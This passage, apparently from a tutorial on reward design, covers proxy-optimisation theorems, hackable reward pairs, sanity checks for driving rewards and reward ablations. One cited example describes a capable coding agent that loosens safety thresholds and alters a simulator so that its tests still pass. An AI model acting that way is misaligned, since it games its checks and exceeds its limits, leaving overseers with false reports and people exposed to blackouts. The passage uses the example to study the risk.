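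Diminishing returns are often enough to produce this situation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The set is compact if utility and resource use are both sums of separate contributions from the attributes, each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows, and the resource cost of an extra unit stays above a fixed positive minimum.

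### A worked example with four attributes

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four values, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The designer includes only revenue and engagement in the proxy, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

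Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being. The squares add up to 80, so some of the budget is unused. The table shows one possible route, in which the agent uses up the spare budget first and then takes equally from diversity and well-being.

| State | Proxy (first two attributes) | Utility (all four) |
|---|---|---|
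| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| (3.7, 3.7, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14.0 | 16.0 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. Utility climbs to 20, the highest value the budget allows, and then falls below where it started. Between the last two rows, utility falls by 1.86 while the proxy rises by only 0.14. In a long training run, most of the loss in utility can therefore come with the last small improvement in the reported proxy.

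The number of omissions and the starting point also matter. If the designer leaves out only well-being, the agent ends with about 5.8 of each of the other three attributes and a utility of 17.3, which is below 20 but better than where it started. If the agent started from (2, 2, 2, 2) instead, with a utility of 8, it would still reach 14.1 with the two-attribute proxy, a large improvement.

### Neth's objections

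Philosopher Sven Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2 in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026). One is that the theorem guarantees harm only if the lower bounds are low enough, and they may not be. Neth's example has two features, such as happiness x and beauty y, neither of which can fall below 0. Utility is x + y, and a state is feasible if 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a utility of about 6.64.

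Now suppose that the proxy is x alone. The agent pushes y down to 0 and x up to about 4.25, where utility is also 4.25. Utility falls if the world started at (3, 3), where it was 6, but rises slightly if the world started at (2, 2), where it was 4, even though the compactness condition holds. The damage is limited because y cannot fall below 0. If y could fall to −1, utility would end at about 3.3, lower than at either starting point.

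Neth's other objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose utility can never be negative. Then every state has a utility of at least 0, including states where some attribute is hugely negative, so the set for u = 0 is unbounded and therefore not compact. Neth's example passes x + y through an S-shaped function that keeps the result between 0 and 1. This preserves the ranking of states, so optimising x does the same kind of damage as before, but Theorem 2 no longer applies. A theorem about when proxies fail should probably cover such cases.

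Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness:

- Minimal Balance: in every feasible state with the highest possible utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Together with Theorem 1, this means that optimising the proxy cannot reach the best outcome.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum in the starting state, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Optimising the proxy then ends somewhere worse than the start.

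In Neth's example, Actual Balance holds for a start at (3, 3) but fails for one at (2, 2), because no state with y = 0 has a utility above 4.25.

Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary, as the content example shows. Starting from (2, 2, 6, 6), where utility is 16, a state with no diversity can have a utility of 17.3, and so can a state with no well-being. Actual Balance therefore fails, but optimising the proxy still lowers utility to 14.1, because it drives both attributes to 0 together. A weaker condition would cover this case by requiring only that the start be better than every feasible state in which all the omitted features are at their minimums. The two conditions are the same when the designer omits a single penalty.

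Neth also defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible utility minus the utility the proxy leads to. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility the proxy leads to. In the content example, the ideal proxy loss is 5.9 and the actual proxy loss is 1.9.

The delivery robot from the first section shows why a designer needs both the ideal and the actual loss. With a weight of 50 on collisions, deleting the penalty lowers the full return from 5 to −7, an ideal loss of 12. If the alternative is no robot, with a return of 0, the actual loss is 7. If the weight is 20 instead, the fast policy has a full return of 2, which is better than no robot but 3.6 less than the careful policy. Someone who compared the fast policy only with having no robot would approve it and miss that the careful policy was better.

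Ideal loss is also the most that is worth spending to measure the missing penalty. Collision sensors and the work of adding the penalty are worth paying for if together they cost the equivalent of less than 12 points per episode.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe one situation in which an omission is safe regardless of the lower bounds. If the agent cannot change the omitted attributes, and the proxy equals utility with those attributes held at their starting values, then every gain in the proxy is an equal gain in utility. A mechanical speed limiter could have this effect for a robot that is dangerous only at high speed. But it is difficult to hold every unmeasured attribute fixed, and the omission is no longer safe if someone removes the limiter.

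### Penalties that stay in the reward with the wrong weight

Including every attribute people care about does not remove the problem, because the proxy can still trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows this when the feasible states are bounded. If some state on the frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling, has a value to people of η or less, then there is a proxy that rises with every attribute and still leads to a value of η or less.

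One of Cross and colleagues' examples is an agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its proxy rises with the number of meals and with customer satisfaction, but an agent that maximises it can still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist, but do not estimate how likely a designer is to write one.

The content example suggests that a roughly correct weight can be good enough. If the designer includes diversity and well-being but gives them half the weight of the other two attributes, the agent ends with a utility of 19.0 out of a possible 20. With a weight of one seventh, it ends at (7, 7, 1, 1), where utility is 16, the same as at the start. The loss grows gradually because the limit on the sum of squares gives a smooth, curved frontier. The delivery robot has only two policies, so its behaviour changes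 abruptly at a weight of about 7.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Learning algorithms often stop before they reach the best policy, so Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether any improvement in the proxy return, not just fully optimising it, could lower the true return. They call two reward functions hackable if some policy A has a higher return than some policy B under one reward and a lower return under the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

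In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and a policy is a choice of which rooms to clean. The table gives the points for each room in that order.

| True reward | Proxy reward | Change | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | One room dropped | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Two rooms dropped | Yes |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | Weights made equal | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Weights made equal | Yes |

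When the proxy leaves out two rooms, it gives a reward of 1 for cleaning only the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, but the true rewards are 1 and 2. In the last row, the proxy gives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, but the true rewards are 2.5 and 3.

Dropping a term is the same kind of error as changing its weight, and either is harmless if it doesn't reverse the order of any two policies. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that all the omitted details together should matter less than any single detail that remains. By this rule, collision penalties usually can't be left out, because designers make one collision count for more than several deliveries.

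The harmless cases depend on the robot having only a few policies to choose from. Suppose it can also act at random. With true rewards of 1, 1, 1 and a proxy of 1, 1, 0, cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 on both. Always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. The first policy is better on the proxy but worse on the true reward, so the pair is now hackable.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Across all policies, including those that act at random, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The argument is simplest for policies that pick a behaviour at random at the start of an episode and stick to it. If two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same return, one policy is best under both and another is worst under both. A mixture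 can follow the best policy with probability p and the worst policy otherwise. Under each reward, any other policy has the same return as the mixture at some value of p. If the two values differ, a mixture with p between them beats the policy under one reward and loses to it under the other, so the pair is hackable. The values must therefore be equal for every policy, which means both rewards rank all policies in the same order.

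Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number keeps the proxy unhackable, but changing only one weight almost never does. Skalse and colleagues also show that considering only near-optimal policies does not help. For any finite list of policies, however, there is always an unhackable proxy that is not just a copy of the true reward.

This standard is too strict for a designer to use as a rule. Suppose the delivery robot's true collision weight is 50 and the designer uses 10. The fast policy then returns 5 under the designer's reward and −7 under the true one, while a robot that never leaves its dock returns 0 under both. The order reverses, so the pair of rewards is hackable, but an agent that trains well will still learn the careful policy at either weight. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and describe their definition as arguably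 too strict. Their finding is still a good reason to distrust an argument that a reward must be safe because it is a simplified version of the right one.

### The case for removing a penalty

Some penalties make behaviour worse. Knox and colleagues found a driving reward that subtracts points for changing lanes. Staying in lane is often sensible, but this penalty would discourage a car from moving over to give more room to a pedestrian or an erratic driver. The penalty is a shaping term, because nobody cares about the number of lane changes in itself.

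Penalties on real outcomes can also discourage useful actions. A fuel penalty slightly reduces the reward for accelerating out of the way of a collision. Knox and colleagues argue that this is acceptable because, with correct weights, the collision penalty far outweighs the fuel penalty, and trading one real outcome against another can improve the overall result. With a shaping term, the agent can earn more reward from the term while the overall result gets worse.

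A designer can delete one of the potential-based shaping terms from the first section without changing the best policy, because subtracting a difference of potentials is the same as adding one with the opposite sign. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) also proved that any other added term may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment, and they traced some well-known shaping failures to such terms.

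Even a small reward term can change which behavior earns the most. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent receives a large reward M for reaching its final goal, then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the designer adds a reward of M/20 for each step at an intermediate goal, the agent does best by staying there forever. If M is 100 and the agent waits about 1,000 steps without reward, reaching the final goal earns about 0.1 per step on average, while staying at the intermediate goal earns 5.

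*CaRL* (2025) argues for simpler rewards in driving. When the researchers trained a car on a complex reward with large batches of data, it learned to stay still on many routes, because it could still earn points for good position and orientation. Their replacement rewards the share of the route completed at each step, multiplied by factors between 0 and 1 that reduce it for minor infractions. Serious infractions end the episode, and collisions and running red lights also bring a final deduction. The simpler reward therefore still penalises collisions, and mostly removes terms that guide how the car drives.

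A reward with few terms can leave out outcomes that matter, as well as shaping terms that only guide the agent toward them. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) compares two driving agents with the same network. One agent's reward covers only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road, while the other's adds terms for lane position, speed and comfort, among others. Lane position is a shaping term, but passengers care about comfort itself. The two rewards also use different collision weights, 0.5 and 3.0, so the comparison cannot show the effect of removing any one term.

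Penalties can also overlap. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one penalty covers collisions and another covers repair costs, so the reward counts damage to the car twice. Deleting the repair penalty would remove the overlap, but also the only term that discourages wear from hard driving. Deleting the collision penalty would remove the term that covers injuries. It is better to take car damage out of the collision penalty and leave the rest.

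### Questions for sorting essential terms from dispensable ones

A term is essential if removing it changes the best policy in a way the designer would reject. The following questions help a designer judge this before training.

1. Does the term measure an outcome that someone cares about? If not, it is a shaping term. The designer can delete it if the agent still learns the task without it, though this needs a test, since a term may be helping the agent learn, as the small collision penalty probably did in the pedestrian experiment.

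2. Can the agent gain on the remaining terms by letting the cost rise? A faster robot makes more deliveries and has more collisions, so its collision penalty is probably essential. If incurring the cost also slows the agent down or makes it fail the task, the remaining terms may already discourage it.

3. How much could the omission cost? Let C_max be the largest possible expected cost per episode. The best policy without the penalty has at least as high a task return as the old one, so its full return can be lower by at most w[C_max − C(old)]. If a collision ends the delivery robot's episode, C_max is 1 and the limit is 50 × 0.98 = 49 points, far more than the return of 5. The designer cannot rule out serious harm on this basis. With a weight of 0.1 the loss could never exceed 0.1 points, and the penalty would hardly matter. The calculation assumes that training finds the best policy, and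 that the weight reflects what the designer really cares about.

4. Does anything else limit the cost, such as a safety filter or a rule that ends the episode, and will it still be there when the agent is in use? If not, the designer should judge the penalty without it.

5. Does another term count the same outcome? If so, the designer can delete the part that overlaps, after checking what else each term covers.

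6. Would a more capable agent change any of these answers? An agent may fail to exploit a missing penalty only because it has not found out how.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give an example in which the harm from a missing penalty depends on how capable the agent is. A coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid, and its reward depends on the number of outages and on simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. A very capable agent could reduce outages by loosening the thresholds, and could alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. These changes would create a serious risk of a large blackout. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to get any code change accepted, so leaving out a penalty for weakening the safeguards would do little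 harm.

Their general proof that capable agents lead to catastrophe relies on strong assumptions, including that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of most others. They also note that most known cases of reward hacking have been harmless, and that designers can usually fix a particular flaw once they have found it. In their model, an agent under limited optimisation pressure can do better than the starting point even with a flawed reward. The designer should therefore go through the questions again whenever the agent becomes more capable.

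## Checking a reward function before training

A designer can find some flaws in a reward function by inspecting it before training an agent. Knox and colleagues developed eight sanity checks for reward functions and applied them to the 19 driving papers in their review. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the researchers. The table lists the checks in an order that suits a designer with a new reward.

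| Check | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Incomplete specification | No clear account of the reward, discount factor, time step or rules for ending an episode |
| Missing attributes | Outcomes people care about that no term measures |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms that measure the same outcome |
| Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a way of behaving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same |
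| Preference orderings | A worse trajectory that has a higher return than a better one |
| Indifference points | A higher return for taking a risk that people would refuse |
| Learnable loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained agents that raises their return |
| Trial-and-error design | Weights that someone tuned until a trained agent behaved well |

A reward function that fails the check on shaping, orderings, indifference points or loopholes has a fault, while failing one of the other four checks is a warning. The checks for loopholes and trial-and-error design involve trained agents, but a designer can run the other six with the formula, a description of the task and some arithmetic.

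### Writing down the whole problem

Only one of the ten papers fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. These details affect how much a penalty matters. Changing the time step, for example, changes the effective weight of every one-off penalty. In one of the rewards, a car earns points equal to its speed in km/h at every time step and loses 100 points for hitting another vehicle. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, so two steps at 60 km/h earn 120 points, which is more than the collision penalty. With steps half as long, the same drive would earn twice as many points, but the penalty would still be 100.

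### Looking for missing outcomes

To find a missing term, a designer can list the outcomes that matter before looking at the formula, then check that each one has a term. The list should include outcomes for everyone the system affects. For a car, Knox and colleagues include passengers, pedestrians, nearby residents, manufacturers and regulators. Official safety statistics are a poor substitute for this list. Miles per collision, for example, measures only distance driven and one kind of bad event.

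The same list also picks out shaping terms, which match no outcome, and redundant terms, which share one.

A reward term that matches an outcome may still measure it badly. The designer can test for this by imagining two trajectories that differ only in that outcome and computing both returns. If the returns are equal, the reward ignores the difference. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes driving rewards that subtract a fixed amount for any collision, so a minor bump at low speed receives the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at high speed. Other driving rewards increase the penalty with the speed of impact or the damage. The review also found that existing vehicle safety standards do not define safety in a way a reward designer could use.

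### Ranking a success, a crash and a parked car

People find it hard to say how many points a drive is worth, but they can often say which of two drives is better. The ordering test uses such judgments. If nearly everyone prefers one trajectory to another, the preferred one should have the higher return.

Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. They assumed that anyone would rather leave the car parked. Nine of the ten papers gave enough information for the calculation, and the reward functions in seven of those nine gave the drive that ends in a crash a higher return than staying parked. The table shows five of the nine, with returns based on Knox and colleagues' assumptions about speed and route length.

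| Task | Penalty for the crash | Crash halfway | Parked | Completed drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 0.00002 at most | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving from camera images | 100 | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 50 | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| Turning at an intersection | 10 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | about 2,326 | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 |

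For the crowd task, the paper prints a crash return of −515.71, but only −2,342 fits its formula and its later results.

The CARLA reward gives one point per metre of progress and subtracts at most 0.00002 points for damage. Wrecking the car therefore lowers the return by no more than losing a fiftieth of a millimetre of progress would. The damage weight would have to be about 25 million times larger for the crash to score lower than staying parked. In the motion planner's reward, a shaping term makes it harder to notice that the penalty is weak. The car earns 7.5 points for each second that no other vehicle is near, so seven such seconds add more points than a collision subtracts.

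All nine rewards give a completed drive a higher return than a crash, so an agent that can drive well still gains by not crashing. The seven that fail are a problem when the agent cannot drive well, because they give a higher return to a policy that always crashes halfway than to one that stays parked. One of the seven comes from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

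*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives a driving example with returns of 10 for a success, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. This reward passes the test because a crash ranks below staying parked. If the 10 points build up evenly along the route, a car that crashes halfway has already earned 5, so the crash penalty must be 55. Any penalty above 5 would also pass. For example, a penalty of 10 gives a crash return of −5, which is still below 0. With no penalty, the crashed car keeps its 5 points and ranks above the parked car, so the reward fails.

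### How much risk the reward allows

An indifference point shows how strong the penalty is. It is the mix of successes and crashes that has the same expected return as staying parked. If p is the share of drives that succeed and G is the return, then

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

With returns of 10, 0 and −50, the equation is 0 = 10p − 50(1 − p), so p = 5/6. Five drives succeed for each one that crashes. Since a crashed drive covers half the route, the distance per crash, measured in complete routes or path lengths, is

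p/(1 − p) + 0.5

This comes to 5.5 path lengths. A car that crashes less often than that has a higher expected return than a parked one.

| Penalty | Crash return | Ordering test | p | Path lengths per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | −50 | Pass | 5/6 | 5.5 |
| 10 | −5 | Pass | 1/3 | 1 |
| None | 5 | Fail | None | None |

With a crash penalty of 10, the reward function passes the ordering test, but driving still breaks even with staying parked when two drives crash for each one that succeeds. With no penalty, there is no break-even point, because even a certain crash earns more than staying parked.

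If the reward for progress builds up evenly and a parked car earns nothing, driving breaks even with staying parked when the number of path lengths per crash equals the penalty divided by the return of a completed drive. Here that is 55/10 = 5.5 or 10/10 = 1. The designer can also choose the penalty from a target crash rate. For driving to break even at one crash per 1,000 path lengths, the penalty must be 1,000 times the return of a completed drive.

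Only the intersection and crowd rewards passed the ordering test. At its indifference point, the intersection reward allows one crash per 5.6 path lengths, which is one every 0.11 km because the path is a turn of about 20 metres. The crowd reward allows one every 1.02 km. Knox and colleagues estimated that drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 travel about 2,000 times that distance per police-reported crash. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than those drivers'. Knox and colleagues describe the human figures as very rough bounds, but a 2,000-fold gap leaves plenty of room for error.

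If the 10-point drive in the example is 1 km long, the collision penalty would have to be about 20,000 to match the drunk teenager. A penalty that large could teach an unskilled agent never to move, much as the penalised agents in the café simulation learned to wait. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a better policy, or starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

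A parked car is a weak standard for an agent that already drives, so the designer can repeat the calculation with a slow, careful drive instead. Suppose the slow drive returns 9 because it takes longer, and a fast drive returns 10 if it succeeds. If a crash returns −50, the fast drive has the higher expected return as long as it crashes less than once in 60 attempts. If a crash returns −5, the limit rises to once in 15 attempts.

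### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The ordering test gives a pass or a fail for each pair of trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues combine many pairs into one score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, the designer computes their returns, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)]

P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The score is 1 when the rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

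A missing term can make the reward tie two behaviors that a person ranks differently, which lowers the score. Suppose a person prefers a smooth drive to a jerky one, and either drive to staying parked. The reward has no comfort term, so it gives both drives 10 points and staying parked fewer. It agrees with the person on two of the three pairs and ties the third, so the score is 2/√(3 × 2), or about 0.82.

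A success, a parked car and a crash make three pairs. With either the full penalty or a penalty of 10, all three pairs are in the right order and the coefficient is 1. Without a penalty, the parked car and the crash are in the wrong order, so the coefficient is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Like the ordering test, the coefficient therefore can't distinguish a penalty of 10 from the full penalty as long as the set contains only single trajectories.

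A person can also rank lotteries, which are random draws between trajectories. Most people would rather leave the car parked than accept an even chance of success or a crash. With the full penalty, this lottery has an expected return of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20, below the parked car's 0. With the penalty of 10, its expected return is 2.5, above the parked car's. Adding this lottery to the set lowers the weakened reward's score to 0.67 and leaves the full reward's at 1.

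| Penalty | Three trajectories | Plus a 50% chance of success | Plus a 90% chance of success | Plus both lotteries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| None | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.4 |

Muslimani and colleagues' own example uses a lottery with a 90 percent chance of success. Its expected return under the full penalty is 4, so even that reward ranks it above staying parked, while a person would probably refuse a one-in-ten chance of a crash. Used alone, this lottery gives the penalties of 55 and 10 the same score. A lottery's expected return exceeds the parked car's whenever its chance of success is greater than p, so each lottery tests one level of risk. A lottery that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 would show that any penalty below about 10,000 is too small, provided the person ranking the options still preferred the parked car.

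Comparing lotteries can also expose faults in the progress terms. Knox and colleagues compare a ride service that always drops its passengers halfway with one that cancels half its trips and completes the rest. A reward for the share of the route completed gives both the same expected return, although they would much prefer the service that cancels.

The coefficient weights every pair equally. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs, and a reward that reverses only one scores 0.97, even if that pair is the crash and the parked car. The designer should therefore read the list of reversed pairs as well as the score.

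Potential-based shaping does not affect the coefficient if all the trajectories have the same starting conditions, because it changes their returns by the same amount. Muslimani and colleagues prove this for episodes that never end, and they prove that multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant at each step does not affect the coefficient either. When some episodes end early, however, adding a constant can change the ranking, as in the DERAIL task.

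### Two studies with reward designers

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 people experienced in reinforcement learning. The task was a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, where the agent can eat only when it is not thirsty and should spend as little time hungry as possible. Participants saw an expert's ranking of 12 trajectories and chose between two reward functions, four times in each condition. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65 percent of the time when they saw only the formulas, 93 percent when they also had the coefficient, and 95 percent when they had both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings. Their average rating of mental workload, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.19 with only the formulas and 1.96 with the coefficient but no plot.

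The study's design choices favored the coefficient. The expert's ranking came from the task's own performance measure, which designers of real systems rarely have. In 11 of the 12 pairs of rewards, agents trained on the better reward spent about 30 to 52 of 200 steps without hunger, compared with one or two steps for agents trained on the worse one. The second of the four weights was positive in all 11 of those worse rewards. It appears to be the weight for being hungry but not thirsty. If so, an agent could have earned points by staying near the water and never eating.

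In a follow-up study in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave another 11 practitioners the harder task of setting all eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. Everyone saw 15 pairs of video clips with an expert's preferences and the returns under their current weights, and six of the 11 also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63 percent of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20 percent for the other group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.042, one-sided test). The group with the coefficient also reported a 30 percent lower workload.

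The groups were very small. The average and standard error for the five people without the coefficient were both 0.20, which is possible only if agents trained on about one of their rewards landed nearly every time and agents trained on the other four almost never did. The coefficient also didn't reduce tuning much, since people with it changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

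The follow-up study also assumed that the eight features were enough to describe the task, so it tested whether the coefficient helps people set weights, not whether it helps them notice a missing term. A low score doesn't show which term is at fault, and the researchers list identifying it as future work.

### Choosing the trajectories to rank

The score depends on which trajectories are in the set. In the hunger task, Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions with 1,200 trajectories and again with smaller sets. The average correlation with the 1,200-trajectory scores was 0.83 for sets of 12 and 0.93 for sets of 25. The researchers recommend including very different kinds of behaviour, and took their own trajectories from partly trained agents with low, medium and high scores.

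A more complex task may need more comparisons. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether the coefficient could predict which of two rewards would train the better racing agent, as judged by an AI model that watched the results. The coefficient needed about 100 comparisons to do clearly better than guessing. Their system had used it to discard bad rewards after only 10 comparisons per round, for at most four rounds, so they concluded that this step probably helped little.

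Designers can also invent trajectories. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), a language model proposes a few measurable features of the task and a plausible range for each. An imagined trajectory is a set of feature totals drawn at random from those ranges, such as few critical cases of disease under a long, strict lockdown. A person or another model then picks the better trajectory in each pair. The researchers don't know how well people can judge imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible.

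They also tested rewards that a language model wrote directly from a detailed description of the true one. In the traffic simulation, the written reward had a coefficient of 1.00 when the true reward was just the average speed of all vehicles, but 0.17 when the true reward also rewarded safe distances between cars. Having a language model judge imagined trajectories from the same description raised the coefficient only from 0.17 to 0.20 in that case, but from 0.21 to 0.84 in one version of the insulin task. A reward based on a careful description of a trade-off may therefore still have the wrong weights.

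Imagined trajectories vary only in the features that a person or model has listed. If nobody lists passenger comfort, no pair of trajectories will differ in comfort, and the coefficient can be 1 even for a reward that ignores it. Recorded trajectories can include effects that nobody thought of, but these influence the ranking only if the person doing it notices them in the video or the data.

The ordering test can miss a fault in a reward if the set of trajectories leaves out the one that reveals it. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025), a car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for each collision and each time it leaves the road. A parked car scores 0, and a car that collides and goes no further scores −0.75, so the reward passes the test. Its indifference point is 1.25 path lengths per crash. But the simulator lets cars continue after a collision,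 and a car that hits another vehicle and still reaches its goal scores 0.25, more than the parked car. Adding this trajectory to the set exposes the fault.

Other failures are harder to foresee. Before training, few people would have thought to include the blocked on-ramp from the traffic experiments.

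## Running a reward ablation and reading its results

A reward function can pass every check on paper and still teach an agent unforeseen behavior, so the designer has to train agents to find out what a term does. In a reward ablation, the designer removes one term, retrains the agent and compares the new policy with the old one. Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, recommends removing one component at a time from any kind of machine learning system to see how it breaks. Reward ablations need extra care because removing a term also changes the scale of the reported return.

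### The procedure

1. Choose the measures before any training. They should include the raw costs, such as falls or collisions per episode, a success rate, and the size of change in each that would matter. A designer who chooses them afterwards can unintentionally pick the ones that favour a preferred reward. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a guide to running experiments, covers this kind of experimenter bias.

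2. Log every term unweighted, including the one under test. The easiest way to remove a term is to set its weight to zero and leave the code that measures it running.

3. Change nothing else. The network, the amount of training, the information the agent receives and the rules for ending an episode should all stay the same.

4. Tune each reward equally. Settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, may suit the full reward better than the reduced one. Each reward needs the same amount of searching for good settings.

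5. Train several agents on each reward, each with a different random seed. The seed is the number that determines the network's starting weights and the chance events in training.

6. Score every policy under every reward on the same test episodes. Some of these episodes should differ from the training conditions.

7. Report the raw costs and success rates beside the returns, for every run, including the failures. *What Broke & Why* (2026), on training language models, also lists whether each ablation finished and how strong a claim it supports.

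The success rate in step 1 should count only safe successes. In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, Hao trained a simulated robot arm to reach a goal past two pillars that it could not see. Passing through a pillar lost the arm some points but did not end the episode. The arm therefore reached the goal in nearly every episode, even under policies that hit a pillar 80 percent of the time. Hao counted an episode as a safe success only if the arm reached the goal without touching a pillar.

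Step 3 is harder when the penalty depends on another trained component. In *FIERCE* (2026), robots practise a peg task and a cup task, and the reward subtracts a penalty for the risk of failure, which a trained predictor estimates. For the ablation, the researchers set the penalty's weight to zero but kept training the predictor. After 300 practice attempts, the success rates on the two tasks were 91 and 93 percent with the penalty and 82 and 88 percent without it. In another ablation, they had to retrain the predictor without one of its inputs. They warn that retraining can change other things the predictor learns, so the missing input may not explain the whole effect.

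For step 4, the designer should tune the settings for each reward using the return measured with that same reward. Choosing settings by collision rate would favor agents that collide less, which would partly make up for the missing penalty. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) recommends tuning on several seeds and testing on different ones, because settings can fit the particular seeds used to choose them. Even small differences in how the agents were trained are worth reporting. With one algorithm, Hao retrained two full-reward agents that had not converged, using twice as many updates, but retrained none of the agents that lacked the term under test. The effect was negligible compared with the very large differences in that experiment, but it could change the result of a closer comparison.

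### A walking robot under three rewards

Suppose a walking robot's reward for an episode is

D − 0.5E − 10F

where D is the distance in metres, E is the energy used and F is the number of falls, at most one per episode. The designer trains one group of agents on this full reward, one without the energy term and one without the fall term, and measures the average D, E and F for each group. Multiplying these by the weights gives the return of each policy under each reward.

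| Policy trained on | D | E | F | Full reward | No energy term | No fall term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 20 | 10 | 0.05 | 14.5 | 19.5 | 15 |
| No energy term | 23 | 24 | 0.10 | 10 | 22 | 11 |
| No fall term | 26 | 12 | 0.60 | 14 | 20 | 20 |

Training software would report each policy's return only on the reward it was trained on: 14.5, 22 and 20. Both ablations look like improvements, but part of each rise comes only from no longer subtracting the penalty from the old policy's return. To compare policies, the designer has to read down a column, where the reward stays the same.

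When trained without the energy term, the robot scores 4.5 points lower under the full reward. It walks 3 metres further, but it uses 2.4 times as much energy and falls twice as often.

Removing the fall term lowers the full return by only 0.5, from 14.5 to 14, which makes the term look almost unnecessary, although the robot now falls in 60 percent of episodes instead of 5 percent. The robot walks 6 metres farther, which adds 6 points, but the extra energy use subtracts 1 and the extra falls subtract 5.5. The full reward penalizes a fall only as much as walking 10 metres less, so the extra distance nearly offsets the added falls and energy use.

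The full return therefore depends on the weight that the designer is testing. If the weight on falls were below about 9.1, the falling robot would have the higher full return. If it were 50, the careful robot would score 12.5 and the falling one −10. The designer can calculate this from the logs without any more training, which is the main reason to log the terms unweighted. The fall rate does not depend on any weight. A designer who cannot accept a robot that falls in most episodes should treat the term as essential and reconsider its weight.

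A difference of 0.5 in return would also be hard to detect. Suppose the returns of agents trained on the same reward with different seeds have a standard deviation σ of 1.5. By a common rule of thumb, an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference d at the 5 percent significance level requires about 16σ²/d² runs with each reward function. Here that is 16 × 2.25/0.25 = 144 runs. If the fall rate has a standard deviation of 0.15, the same formula gives just over one run for a difference of 0.55. The rule is unreliable for such small samples, but five or ten runs would be plenty.

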